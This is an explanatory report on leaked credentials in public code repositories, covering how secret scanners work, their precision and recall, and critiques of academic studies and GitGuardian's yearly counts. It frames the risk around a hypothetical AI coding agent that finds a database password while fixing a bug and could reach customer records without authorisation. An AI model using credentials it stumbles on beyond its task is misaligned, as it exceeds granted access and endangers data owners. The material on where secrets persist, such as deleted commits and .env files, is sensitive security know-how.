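# How many passwords and keys leak into code, configuration and build systems, and what an AI agent could reach with them

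## What a leaked secret is and how scanners count them

In software security, a secret is a string that grants access to a system or proves an identity, such as a password, an API key (the string a program sends to an online service to identify its account), a token or a private key. A web shop, for example, needs a password for its database and a key for its payment provider. A careful developer has the program fetch each secret from protected storage when it needs it. Many developers instead write the secret in plain text into the code or a configuration file. This is called a hardcoded secret, and anyone who can read the file can use it.

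A developer might ask an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by reading files, running commands and calling services) to fix a bug on an online shop's checkout page. When the agent opens a configuration file to see how the program connects to its database, it finds the address, user name and password. The agent can now access customer records, though nobody decided that the job required it. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task.

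How often an agent would find such a password depends on how many there are in the places where agents work. A repository is a project's folder of files and the record of all changes to them, and many projects keep theirs on the website GitHub. Each recorded change is called a commit. Old commits stay in the record, so a deleted password usually remains readable there. An .env file is a short text file of settings that a program loads when it starts. Developers should keep it out of the repository, but some forget. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run on another machine, and sometimes also contains secrets that were in the project's folder. A build log is the text that a machine prints while it assembles and tests the program.

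### How a scanner finds a secret

The large counts come from scanners, programs that flag strings that might be secrets, because people can't read billions of files. A flagged string is a candidate until a person or program checks it. Scanners differ in design, but the steps below are common, and each can fail in its own way.

Scanners first search for known patterns using regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of sets of strings. These easily pick out the fixed prefixes that some providers give their keys. For example, an access key ID for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, starts with AKIA followed by sixteen capital letters or digits. Secrets are called specific if their format identifies the provider and generic if it doesn't, as with most passwords.

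Scanners that search by pattern also report strings that have the right format but aren't secrets. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for keys from Stripe, a payment company, that accepts "sk_live_" followed by a row of ones. Another rule, for tokens from the code-hosting service GitLab, flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", part of a documentation URL, because it was a suitable length and appeared near the word "gitlab".

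Pattern-based scanners also miss every secret that no rule covers, and some that existing rules should catch. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated artificial credentials from scanners' own rules and placed them in different contexts, such as quotation marks, a function call or a settings file. Mishra's own scanner caught at least 99.76% of them in ten such contexts but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had an unrelated fault. It accepted a credential only if a character from a fixed list followed it, which affected six of the nine credential types it could detect. In practice, one common token format never triggers the hyphen fault, while about one in 64 tokens of another format triggers it.

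For generic secrets, many scanners fall back on randomness, which they estimate with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i, and H is in bits per character. The invented string "x7Kq7mx2" has eight characters, of which x and 7 each appear twice (p = 1/4) and K, q, m and 2 appear once each (p = 1/8). The two repeated characters contribute 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1 bit and the four single ones 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 1.5 bits, so H = 2.5. The word "password" also has eight characters, but only the s repeats, so its entropy is 2.75 and it counts as more random than the invented string, despite being a dictionary word.

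The problem persists with some longer strings. Basak and colleagues compare "ThisIsAReallyLongString" with a 47-character jumble of digits and letters. The formula gives 4.09 bits for the phrase and 4.12 for the jumble (the paper prints the values the other way round), so no sensible threshold separates them. Entropy filters also wrongly keep commit IDs as possible secrets. These are the long, random-looking labels that Git, the standard program for recording changes, gives to every commit.

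The secrets that an entropy threshold wrongly drops are mostly passwords. Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, classify short secrets with an entropy below 3.5 as passwords. The entropy of an eleven-character string cannot exceed log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, even if every character is different. A scanner that requires 3.5 bits will therefore never flag a password of eleven characters or fewer.

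Filters then remove candidates that look like examples. In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) rejected a string if its entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its type, if it contained an English word of at least five letters from a list of 2,298, or if it contained a run of four repeated, ascending or descending characters. These rules reject the placeholder AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX. Shorter length thresholds throw out genuine keys that spell something by chance, and longer ones let placeholders through. A word filter would also discard many passwords that people chose themselves, though Meli and colleagues did not include passwords in their study. Some tools filter more crudely. When Basak and colleagues tested ggshield, the scanner made by the security company GitGuardian, it skipped all HTML files, although HTML was among the five file types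 with the most secrets in their test data.

Machine-learning classifiers also use the surrounding text, typically a couple of hundred characters on either side of the candidate. A trained model can learn that a key under the heading "Example" is probably an example. It can still mistake a convincing sample key for a real one, and it can miss a real key when the window is too small. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) found that a model missed some long private keys because they overran its input, and that doubling the input length reduced the misses.

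Finally, verification means testing the candidate with a harmless request to the service it belongs to. For AWS, the open-source scanner TruffleHog calls a function that only returns the identity of the key's owner. Verification can shrink a count enormously. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found 1,748 live secrets among about 2 million candidates on the web. But a secret that fails the test may still work. TruffleHog did not report a working secret if the service was unreachable during the test. A database password may work only from inside a company's network, where an outside scanner cannot test it but an agent on a developer's machine perhaps could. False positives also occur, but less often. Basak and colleagues found dummy server addresses among the "verified" results.

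### Four meanings of "valid"

Because studies stop at different steps, they use similar words for different findings. Meli and colleagues call a string valid if it is a true instance of its type, which they judge by its form and apparent randomness. They did not try to log in with any of the strings, so some may have stopped working years ago. Demir and colleagues call a credential valid only if the provider accepted it when they tested it. "Live" is the clearer word for a secret that the service still accepts.

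A secret can be real without being sensitive. Meli and colleagues give the example of a private key in the test files of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its owners publish it on purpose, and nobody is harmed if others read it. To decide whether a secret is sensitive, someone has to look at the surrounding project, and people disagree. The labels used by Rahman and colleagues marked certain Stripe test keys beginning "pk_test_" as secret, but their model classified them as harmless based on the naming pattern and earlier examples. Rahman and colleagues note that Stripe's own documentation describes such keys as accessible from the customer's side.

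A secret's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. One live key may only read a public mailing list, while another can delete a company's servers. Scope matters most for the agent in the checkout example, but scanners check it least. A successful verification request usually shows little more than that the service accepts the key.

### Units of counting

Suppose a small company has ten repositories, two of which contain secrets. In the repository "shop", the database password is in the .env file, in config.py and twice in deploy.sh, which also contains a cloud key. In "admin", the same database password is in settings.yaml. The .env file in "shop" also used to contain a payment key. A developer deleted that line last month but never revoked the key, so it still works. The company revoked the cloud key a year ago.

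| What the scanner counts | Latest files only | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 6 | 7 |
| Unique secrets | 2 | 3 |
| Affected files | 4 | 4 |
| Affected repositories | 2 | 2 |
| Unique secrets that are live | 1 | 2 |

A unique secret is one distinct string, and each place where it appears is an occurrence. All the figures in the table are correct, so a headline could accurately say that the company leaked seven secrets or one. The right unit depends on the question. Counts of files and occurrences help estimate how likely an agent is to come across a secret during its work. The agent's access after that depends on the unique live secrets and their scope, since finding the same password five times gives it no more access than finding it once. The history column applies only if the agent reads old commits, which coding agents can do with an ordinary Git command.

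### How good the tools are

Two measures describe a scanner's accuracy. Precision is the share of its findings that are real secrets, and recall is the share of the real secrets that it finds. Measuring either requires a collection in which someone has already established which strings are real secrets.

The usual collection is SecretBench, a dataset of labelled strings from public GitHub repositories. To build it, Basak, Neil and colleagues (*SecretBench*, 2023) ran 761 regular expressions over a public snapshot of GitHub from September 2022 and found at least one match in more than 2.2 million repositories. They removed copies, inactive projects and projects with a single contributor or only a few commits, which left 89,070. An algorithm then picked 818 of these to cover as many kinds of secret as possible, with at least ten repositories for each common pattern and at least two for each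 rare one. That is a sensible way to test tools, but the share of secrets in SecretBench does not measure how common secrets are on GitHub.

TruffleHog and Gitleaks then searched the 818 repositories, including their history, and produced 97,479 candidates. Two researchers labelled every candidate by hand and accepted 15,084 as true secrets. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). They also wrote to the developers behind 200 candidates; of the 56 who replied, 44 agreed with the label, 6 disagreed and 6 were unsure. The team never tested the secrets against a service, so a "true" secret in SecretBench may not be live. The dataset paper gives 4,014 unique true secrets and the later comparison gives 4,457, possibly because the comparison counted a string again for each repository that contained it.

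Only 150 of the 15,084 true secrets are passwords, and another 162 are database and server addresses. Most are private keys and API keys. Researchers have therefore trained and ranked most detectors on data with almost no secrets like the one in the checkout example.

Basak and colleagues compared nine tools on these repositories. The tools have changed since, so the results are out of date, but they explain why counts from that period vary so much. The table gives recall both by occurrence, where the tool had to report the right commit, file and line, and by unique secret, where one hit anywhere in the repository was enough.

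| Tool (2022–2023 versions) | Precision | Recall by occurrence | Recall by unique secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" (vendor unnamed) | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | not measurable | 17% |
| SpectralOps | 1% | not measurable | 67% |
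| Whispers | 1% | 1% | 38% |

The recall of GitHub's scanner is twelve times higher by one count than by the other. (The paper's running text gives a recall of 6%, which matches neither.) The tools also found different secrets, with Gitleaks reporting only 18% of the unique true secrets that ggshield did. When Basak and colleagues turned on verification in TruffleHog, its precision rose from 6% to 90%, but its output fell from almost 100,000 alerts to 611 secrets.

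Gitleaks' good results may be overstated, because SecretBench contains only what Gitleaks or TruffleHog had already flagged. If another tool found a secret that both had missed, it would be counted as a false positive. *AssetHarvester* (2024), a study of secrets and the systems they protect, found 86 secrets missing from SecretBench by tracing how data flows through the code.

More recent tests have not produced a clear ranking either. Mishra compared three scanners on the ten credential types they had in common and found no statistically significant difference in recall. The tools' ranking by false alarms on artificial test data was reversed on 292,527 lines of real code. In some settings, false alarms still make up most of scanners' raw output. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had security experts review 2,000 random TruffleHog findings from three code-hosting sites, and fewer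 than 3.4% were genuine leaks.

Detectors based on language models score far better in published tests. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, candidate strings with their surrounding code and asked whether each was a secret. The model reached 82% precision and 86% recall without examples, and 93% precision and 95% recall with several. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did even better after training on SecretBench, reaching an F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.985.

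However, half of the candidates in that test were real secrets, compared with 34 per 1,000 in Wang and colleagues' sample. At the same error rates, GPT-4o prompted without examples would correctly flag about 29 of those 34 secrets and wrongly flag about 179 other candidates, so its precision would drop from 82% to roughly 14%. The small trained model wrongly flagged only four of 1,500 non-secrets, so its precision would stay above 90%, provided that it performs as well on new code.

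Published scores for trained detectors are probably somewhat too high, because test data can duplicate training data. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) compared the code around the candidate secrets in SecretBench and found that 69.3% of the samples had an exact duplicate. If a researcher splits such data at random, many test cases also appear in training, and a model can remember them. Soltaniani and Ghafari trained four detectors and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On cases without duplicates, a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, fell from 0.89 to 0.65. GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Models that understand more of the code seem to lose less.

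Argus, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses several GPT-4o agents to check a candidate secret's format, then the surrounding text, then how the rest of the project uses it. In a test of 97 cases, it achieved 96% precision and 95% recall, compared with 72% and 93% for GPT-4o alone and 79% and 46% for Gitleaks. These numbers are uncertain because the test was small and all the cases were originally TruffleHog findings.

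Such results are also indirect evidence of whether an agent would notice a secret in a file it had opened for another purpose. They are only indirect because the researchers pointed the model at one string and asked about it. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) comes closer, describing a benchmark in which a language model read the JavaScript files of 113 business applications and extracted whatever it classified as a high-impact secret. A second company's model, GPT-5.5, agreed with 207 of the 247 extractions. An analyst then added 27 secrets that the first model had missed. The final list contained 194 secrets, so the first model had missed at least 14% of them. The true figure could be higher. *SecretSifter* (2026), which tests its author's own tool on a similar benchmark from a single organisation, notes that a secret overlooked by both the model and the analyst would not appear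 in the answer key.

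## The first GitHub-wide academic study, 2017 to 2018

Early counts of leaked keys on GitHub were small or rough. Meli and colleagues knew of only one earlier peer-reviewed count, from 2015, which searched the Java files of 84 repositories and looked only for AWS keys. Their own study, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2019, covered millions of repositories and 19 kinds of secret. Its figures are old, but the team documented each step from the search query to the final count, so readers can work out what the headline number includes.

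The team first worked out which keys have a recognisable format. It picked about 50 popular services whose keys could do damage if misused, created ten sets of credentials for each, and looked for features that all ten shared. Eleven platforms, including Google, AWS and Stripe, gave their keys a recognisable format, which yielded 15 patterns. Four more patterns covered private keys, the secret halves of the key pairs that computers use to prove their identity or decrypt messages. Private keys are easy to spot because they usually sit between fixed header and footer lines.

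### Two collections, two ratios

From 31 October 2017 to 20 April 2018, Meli and colleagues queried GitHub's code search every half hour. The search did not accept patterns, so they searched for telltale strings such as "api_key" and "AKIA", downloaded the newest results and ran their patterns on those files. In a three-day test, this schedule caught 98.9% of the files that matched the queries. Over nearly six months they collected 4.4 million files from 681,784 repositories, and 109,278 of those repositories contained at least one pattern match.

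The 109,278 repositories with leaked secrets were 16% of the repositories the search found, which is different from the share of all GitHub repositories that leak secrets. The search found a repository only if one of its files contained a string like "api_key". Also searching for "config" would have added many more harmless repositories and lowered the percentage, even though developers were leaking just as many keys. The 109,278 were roughly 0.5% of the about 24 million public repositories on GitHub at the time. The true share was higher, because the search returned only files that GitHub had newly indexed in those months.

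The second collection is better for estimating how common leaks are, because it includes files regardless of their contents. Google publishes a weekly copy of the GitHub repositories that carry an open-source licence, and Meli and colleagues ran their patterns over the copy of 4 April 2018, which held 2.3 billion files in 3,374,973 repositories. The patterns matched in 52,117 repositories, or about one in 65. Counted by file, the rate was one in 23,000. An agent that opened files at random would therefore rarely find one of these secrets, but an agent fixing a program is more likely to, because it opens the files that connect the program to other services, where secrets are likely to be.

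Even the 1.5% is an approximation. The licensed repositories were about 13% of the public ones, and people who add a licence probably mean to share their project and may take more care. The count also includes keys their owners published on purpose and leaves out every secret that doesn't fit one of the 19 patterns.

Together, the two collections contained 201,642 unique strings, of which only 7,044 appeared in both. This total includes all pattern matches, including the fewer than 1% that filters would have removed as example keys.

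Meli and colleagues also report a median of 1,793 unique candidates a day for the search collection, and their abstract refers to thousands of new, unique secrets every day. These rates are hard to reconcile with their totals. The search found 134,887 unique candidates in 172 days, or about 784 a day. The lowest daily count of occurrences was 2,516, which over 172 days would come to more than the 403,258 reported for the whole period. Perhaps the scan did not run every day, or the daily figures count a string again whenever it reappeared. The lower rate of about 784 a day is safer to quote.

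### What the strings were

| Type | Unique strings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google API keys | 85,311 | 42.3% |
| Private keys, all four kinds | 52,625 | 26.1% |
| Google OAuth IDs | 47,814 | 23.7% |
| Twitter access tokens | 7,935 | 3.9% |
| AWS access key IDs | 4,648 | 2.3% |
| All other keys and tokens | 3,309 | 1.6% |

Google's two types make up about two thirds of the total. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on a user's account with another service, and an OAuth ID identifies the program. Meli and colleagues note that people often don't regard the ID as secret, but they collected it because the matching secret is usually nearby. Google API keys work on their own, but their value varied, and some gave more access years later. One GitHub user had 564 of these keys in repositories that republished YouTube videos, apparently to get around Google's limits on requests.

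AWS keys can be used to run expensive computations or to open and change a company's stored data, but they made up only one in 43 of the strings. Some appeared to be credentials for a website that millions of American college applicants rely on, and others for a government agency in Western Europe. Keys for the payment companies Stripe, Square and Braintree accounted for 301 of the strings. Another 10,000 leaked OAuth IDs would have raised the headline count by 5%, but would have increased the access an outsider could gain by much less.

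### How many were sensitive

To estimate how many of the strings put their owners at risk, Meli and colleagues drew a random sample of 240, half of them AWS key IDs and half RSA keys, the most common kind of private key. Two of three raters, all co-authors of the paper, examined each string in its file and repository on GitHub. They classed it as sensitive, not sensitive, impossible to decide or not a secret. They agreed in 88.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.753. The third rater judged the disputed cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the group then settled them. The team excluded nine strings, five because the raters couldn't decide and four because they weren't secrets.

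The team then treated the AWS keys as representative of all API keys, and the RSA keys as representative of all private keys. On that assumption, 93.74% of the API keys and 76.24% of the private keys were sensitive, or 89.10% of the two groups combined.

The 89% estimate depends heavily on this assumption. AWS key IDs and RSA keys make up only 21% of the unique strings, and the raters examined none of Google's, which make up most of the collection. Counting the OAuth IDs as not sensitive lowers the estimate to about 67%. Neither figure measures how many of the secrets still worked.

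The number of owners gives some further evidence of whether a string is a real secret, because a real secret normally belongs to one person or company, while many people copy a sample key from a tutorial. Meli and colleagues found that 93.58% of the unique strings appeared in the repositories of a single owner. In the manual review, 91.67% of single-owner AWS keys were sensitive, against 66.67% of those with several owners. For RSA keys, the shares were 75% and 38.33%. (These shares probably still include the nine discarded strings, since the overall estimate of 93.74% is higher than both AWS figures.) "Owner" means the account that holds the repository, because the team couldn't identify who had committed each secret. The YouTube user's 564 Google keys could therefore count as single-owner secrets, although Meli and colleagues suspect that the user obtained them by fraud.

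The copied keys also distort counts of occurrences. The most common 0.1% of RSA keys, which were probably test keys, accounted for nearly half of all RSA key occurrences. One secret had a single owner but appeared in 5,502 files.

### Credentials in two parts

Many of the strings are only half of a credential. An AWS access key ID, for example, works like a user name, and a program also needs the secret access key, a string of 40 characters without a fixed prefix. One half is useless by itself, so Meli and colleagues searched the five lines before and after each string for text in the form of the other half. In the search collection, they found a match in at least 80% of the files for every type of two-part credential, and in nearly 90% for Google OAuth IDs. This "parallel leakage", as they call it, was less common in the licensed repositories.

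The rates are probably somewhat too high, because the patterns for the second half are loose. Any run of 40 letters and digits, such as a Git commit ID, can pass for an AWS secret key. The team also accepted a Google API key near an OAuth ID as the second half, though it doesn't complete the credential. But the basic result is easy to believe. A program needs both halves, so developers write them next to each other, and an agent that reads one will nearly always read the other. The team also found 729 files with secrets for two or more platforms.

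The owner of a private key can also encrypt it with a passphrase as a second layer of protection. Meli and colleagues report that none of the RSA keys they collected had a passphrase, but their pattern may have guaranteed this result. In the usual format, an encrypted key starts with a line beginning "Proc-Type:", and the pattern printed in the paper allows no hyphen in that position, so it would have skipped such keys. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how developers store their keys.

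The results for OpenVPN, a program that connects a computer to a private network, are more informative because they are among the few in the study that count a particular kind of access. An OpenVPN configuration file can contain a private key and can also require the user to type a password. Of the 1,890 such files with RSA keys in the search collection, 13.18%, or about 250, did not require a password. In the licensed collection it was 1.08% of 5,390, or about 58. A stranger could have used any of these files to enter the network unless the owner had since withdrawn the key or shut down the server.

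### The passwords it left out

Meli and colleagues left out passwords, which can be almost any string in any type of file, and API keys without a distinctive format. They also chose not to test any secret, even with a harmless request, because this might have cost the owner money or exposed private data.

*Automated Detection of Password Leakage from Public GitHub Repositories* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2022) presents PassFinder, a tool that detects leaked passwords with two neural networks. One classifies the string itself, and was trained on 58 million passwords that people had chosen for the networking site LinkedIn, 25 million random strings and 16 million ordinary strings from popular software projects. The other uses the six lines before and after the string to predict whether that code logs in to something. PassFinder reports a password only if both networks flag it.

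Feng and colleagues tested PassFinder on 5,000 files in which they had marked 395 passwords by hand. It reached 81.5% precision and 80.5% recall. The best regular expressions they could find in existing tools reached 56.7% recall and 6.2% precision, so about 15 in 16 of their alarms were false.

The team then searched GitHub for 75 days in the summer of 2021. PassFinder reported 142,479 passwords, about 1,900 a day, in 64,045 (11.88%) of the 539,012 repositories that the search returned. Those repositories came from queries such as "@gmail.com password", so the percentage, like the earlier study's 16%, doesn't measure how common leaked passwords are across GitHub.

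Two doctoral students reviewed 4,000 of the reported passwords. They found that 820 were not passwords and judged 3,138 to be sensitive. If the same share holds across the full collection, it contains about 112,000 sensitive passwords. The team did not try to log in with any of them.

Of the sensitive passwords in the sample, 72% belonged to email accounts. A Gmail password can also open other Google services, so the Gmail passwords may give access to more than most of the Google keys in the older study. Another 395, or 13%, were for databases, servers and similar infrastructure, and 89 of those appeared with a public network address, so a reader would have known where to use them. These proportions partly reflect the search terms, because the team combined words like "password" with 14 other terms, eight of which were email domains.

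PassFinder also misses some passwords that an agent could find. Feng and colleagues searched only source files in ten programming languages and extracted only strings in quotation marks. They dropped very common passwords because a reader can't tell whether such a string is a real password or a placeholder. Both studies would have missed a database password in an .env file, which is a very common place to keep one.

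### Removed from the file, kept in the history

From 4 April 2018, Meli and colleagues checked whether each newly found secret was still in the current version of its repository, every hour for the first day and then daily. About 6% had disappeared within an hour, 12% within a day and 19% after 16 days. Most owners who removed a secret did so quickly, usually by editing or deleting the file while keeping the repository. Three years later, Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern for passwords, with owners having removed 7.92% after two days and just under 17.68% after 16.

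When Meli and colleagues committed a known string to their own repository, it typically appeared in GitHub's search results after 20 seconds, so an attacker could find a leaked secret almost as soon as it was committed.

To remove a secret from earlier commits as well, a developer has to rewrite the repository's history, replacing the old commits with new ones that never contained the secret. Meli and colleagues found no monitored repository where anyone had done this.

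The method behind this zero is open to doubt. The team requested the original commit from GitHub and, if GitHub returned it, concluded that nobody had rewritten the history. But the paper also reports that GitHub still returned the contents of rewritten commits to anyone who knew the commit's ID. If this was also true of the team's requests, the check could have missed some rewrites. Feng and colleagues inspected the commit histories by hand and also found none, which makes the result more credible.

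Some developers on GitHub and similar sites rewrite a repository's history to hide secrets. In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) compared successive states of 111 million repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that revisits public repositories and keeps every state it has seen. They found altered histories in 1.22 million. In about 75,000 repositories, or 0.07% of all those compared, a file whose name suggested a secret had disappeared from the history. A file with "key" in its name can be harmless, but a manual check of a random sample found real credentials. The archive misses any leak that a developer erases between two visits, so the true number of clean-ups is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for rewriting to be a common response.

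Rewriting the repository's history is not reliable either. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commits may remain accessible in other people's copies, in cached pages and through pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). An agent working in a copy made before the clean-up would still be able to read the secret.

In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov examined commits that owners had tried to delete since 2020 and found thousands of secrets that still worked. One was a developer's GitHub token with administrator rights over every repository of Istio, a widely used program for managing traffic between the parts of large applications. An outsider could have used it to change the code or publish a manipulated release. The Istio team revoked the token after Brizinov reported it.

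Revoking the secret would have solved the problem in each of these cases, but developers seldom do that first. In autumn 2025, Truffle Security, the company behind the scanner TruffleHog, traced 22,000 live secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-hosting sites, for its report *Leaked and Still Live*. When developers tried to fix a leak, the vast majority overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote the history, and the key kept working. The sample overrepresents failed repairs, because revoked secrets would not have been live at the time of the scan.

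In late 2018, GitHub began reporting some leaked keys to the companies that issued them, which can then revoke them. It now also stops several secrets per minute from reaching a repository. Yearly industry counts since the study have used broader methods. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the count rose from about 11 million new secrets in 2021 to 28.6 million in 2025.

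## GitGuardian's yearly counts of public GitHub

GitGuardian, the company behind the count of 28.6 million, sells organisations tools for finding and managing secrets. According to its first yearly report, it has monitored every public commit on GitHub since July 2017. When it finds a secret, it emails the author of the commit for free. When GitGuardian (2026) announced the latest edition in March 2026, it recommended dedicated governance of machine credentials, which it also sells. Large counts are good for its business, so its counting method matters.

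### How GitGuardian counts

The yearly figure counts the secrets that developers added in that year's commits, not those remaining from earlier years. GitGuardian scans the commits with a large set of detectors, each a group of rules for one kind of secret. Some detectors look for specific secrets, and others look for generic ones using clues such as a string assigned to a variable called "password".

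Some of GitGuardian's detectors raise many false alarms, such as the one for GitHub access tokens, whose broad pattern also matches harmless strings. GitGuardian counts a secret found by these detectors only if it was live when it first appeared. AWS keys have a distinctive prefix, so they count without this check. A machine-learning filter then removes strings that look like secrets but seem harmless in context. The company also excludes repositories with extreme leak rates, such as those where a new secret might appear every minute.

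The live check keeps out false alarms, but it also drops genuine tokens that their owners had already revoked. The total combines secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them with secrets that nobody tested, so it isn't a count of live secrets. For 2023, the company reported 3,698,686 unique secrets and confirmed that 644,947 were live when it first found them. Many of the others can't be tested automatically.

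GitGuardian accepts that its filter discards some borderline cases, including test credentials, in exchange for more confidence in the rest. It reports a precision of about 99% or more in internal tests, but it is unclear whether this describes the final count or only the filter's own decisions. In the previous two editions, the company accepted a false positive rate of about 20% for generic detectors to miss fewer real secrets. Generic secrets make up about 12.8 million of the 2025 total, so an error rate of 20% would mean about 2.6 million false entries, and 1% would mean about 130,000.

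Excluding extreme repositories is reasonable, since one runaway program could distort a whole year's count. But GitGuardian gives no threshold, and readers can't tell how many secrets the rule removes.

The 2026 edition also does not define the unit of its headline figure, 28.6 million, but it is probably occurrences rather than distinct secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2024* (2024) describes that year's headline figure of 12.8 million as occurrences, although the web summary of the same edition, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl*, calls them "new secrets". The summary separately gives 3.7 million unique secrets, so each distinct string appeared about 3.5 times on average. At the same ratio, the 28.6 million would be about 8.3 million distinct strings, which is the better starting point for estimating how much access the leaked secrets give.

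### More leaks or more code

GitGuardian counted about 11 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2021, 14 million in 2022, 18 million in 2023 and 21 million in 2024, then 28,649,024 in 2025. The 34% increase in 2025 was the largest in the series. Public GitHub also grew unusually fast that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.6 million | +34% |
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
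| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |
| Secrets per active developer | 1.25 | 1.26 | almost none |

(The 2024 figures for secrets and commits follow from the growth rates that GitGuardian gives.)

On these numbers, leaking did not become more common in 2025. Developers produced far more code and leaked secrets at about the usual rate. In the body of its report, GitGuardian likewise describes the number of secrets per repository as "remarkably stable" and attributes the rise in secrets to the volume of code. Its headline comparison is that secrets have grown 1.6 times as fast as the developer population since 2021 (152% against 98%). This is correct but gives a different impression, because most of the rise in secrets per developer came before 2024. The number rose from about 1.0 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2023, and then only to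 1.26 by 2025.

The change in secrets per commit depends on whose commit count is used. GitHub's own yearly statistics, *Octoverse* (2025), show nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, up 25%. With that growth rate, secrets per commit would have risen by about 7% instead of falling by 6%. Part of the difference between the two companies' commit counts is timing. GitHub's year ran from September 2024 to August 2025 (It's FOSS, *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, 2025), so it missed the last four months of a year of rapid growth. Four months can't explain a factor of two, however, so the companies must be counting different things. GitGuardian's figure is the better match for its own secrets because it describes the commits that the company scanned.

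The share of repositories with at least one secret looks less stable. GitGuardian reported 4.6% for both 2023 and 2024, and 5.6% for 2025. This share can rise while the average number of secrets per repository stays the same, but the increase could also come from the new detectors. For an agent starting work in a public repository, the 5.6% (about one in 18) is more informative than the yearly total. The share is several times higher in companies' internal repositories.

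Another probable mistake in the 2026 edition is GitGuardian's claim that 1.5% of the 1.94 billion commits contained an exposed credential. Dividing the 28.65 million secrets by the number of commits gives 1.48%, but one commit can contain several secrets, so the share of commits that leak is lower. For 2023, GitGuardian reported 11.6 occurrences of secrets per 1,000 commits, but only about 7 in 1,000 commits exposed any. If the ratio was similar in 2025, about 0.9% of commits leaked a secret. GitGuardian also uses the 1.5% as the baseline for judging AI-assisted commits, so the error carries over into that comparison.

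GitHub has counted the share more directly. A push uploads one or more commits from a developer's machine, and GitHub screens public pushes for secrets in known provider formats. Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) reports that the number of screened pushes grew by a factor of 2.84 between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, while the number with credentials grew by a factor of 2.59. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share over those nine quarters, and comments that developers are not becoming more careless but are "being outpaced". GitHub screens pushes before accepting them, so its figures probably include pushes that it then blocked. If so, they measure how often developers try to upload a secret, whereas GitGuardian counts only the secrets that get through. The agreement between the two is good evidence that developers'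 habits have changed little, at least for secrets with a known format.

A scan by Truffle Security seems to contradict this, but the increase it found would appear even if developers had always leaked secrets at the same rate. For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), the company searched an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public repositories and tested the possible secrets it found in July 2026. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, the number of live secrets per million files has increased steadily since 2010. Owners have had sixteen years to revoke a key from 2010 but only about one to revoke a key from 2025, so older files would contain fewer live secrets.

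### The same year in three editions

GitGuardian's figure for a given year changes from one edition to the next.

| Year of the commits | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10 million | – | about 14 million |
| 2023 | 12.8 million | about 19 million | about 18 million |
| 2024 | – | 23.8 million | about 21 million |
| 2025 | – | – | 28.6 million |

(The "about" figures in the 2024 and 2025 editions are calculated from the growth rates printed there.)

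The largest revision raised the count for 2023 by almost half, by adding generic secrets that GitGuardian had left out of the 2024 edition. GitGuardian says it had excluded any doubtful case to avoid a flood of false positives. By the time of *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), it had machine-learning models that could identify more generic secrets with confidence. The earlier exclusion was reasonable for a company that emails developers about its findings, because people soon ignore a service that keeps raising false alarms. The 23.8 million therefore covers a broader selection of secrets than the more cautious 12.8 million.

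For its 2026 edition, the company strengthened the filter and reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make old and new figures comparable. This lowered the count for 2024 by about 10%. Comparing headline numbers from different editions therefore gives the wrong trend. The increase from the 12.8 million printed for 2023 to the 28.6 million for 2025 is 124%, compared with about 59% in the reprocessed series. Starting from the 23.8 million printed for 2024 understates growth in 2025, giving 21% instead of 34%.

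Other percentages could mislead in the same way. GitGuardian reported that 11.7% of commit authors leaked a secret in 2023 and 15% in 2024. The company had just begun to count many more generic secrets, so the rise may not mean that developers became less careful.

Some doubt about the latest increase remains even after reprocessing. GitGuardian added 105 specific detectors in 2025, and specific secrets rose from about 9.9 to 15.9 million, or from 46.3% to 55.4% of the total. Generic secrets rose only from about 11.5 to 12.8 million. More than four fifths of the year's increase therefore came from specific secrets, the category for which the company had added detectors.

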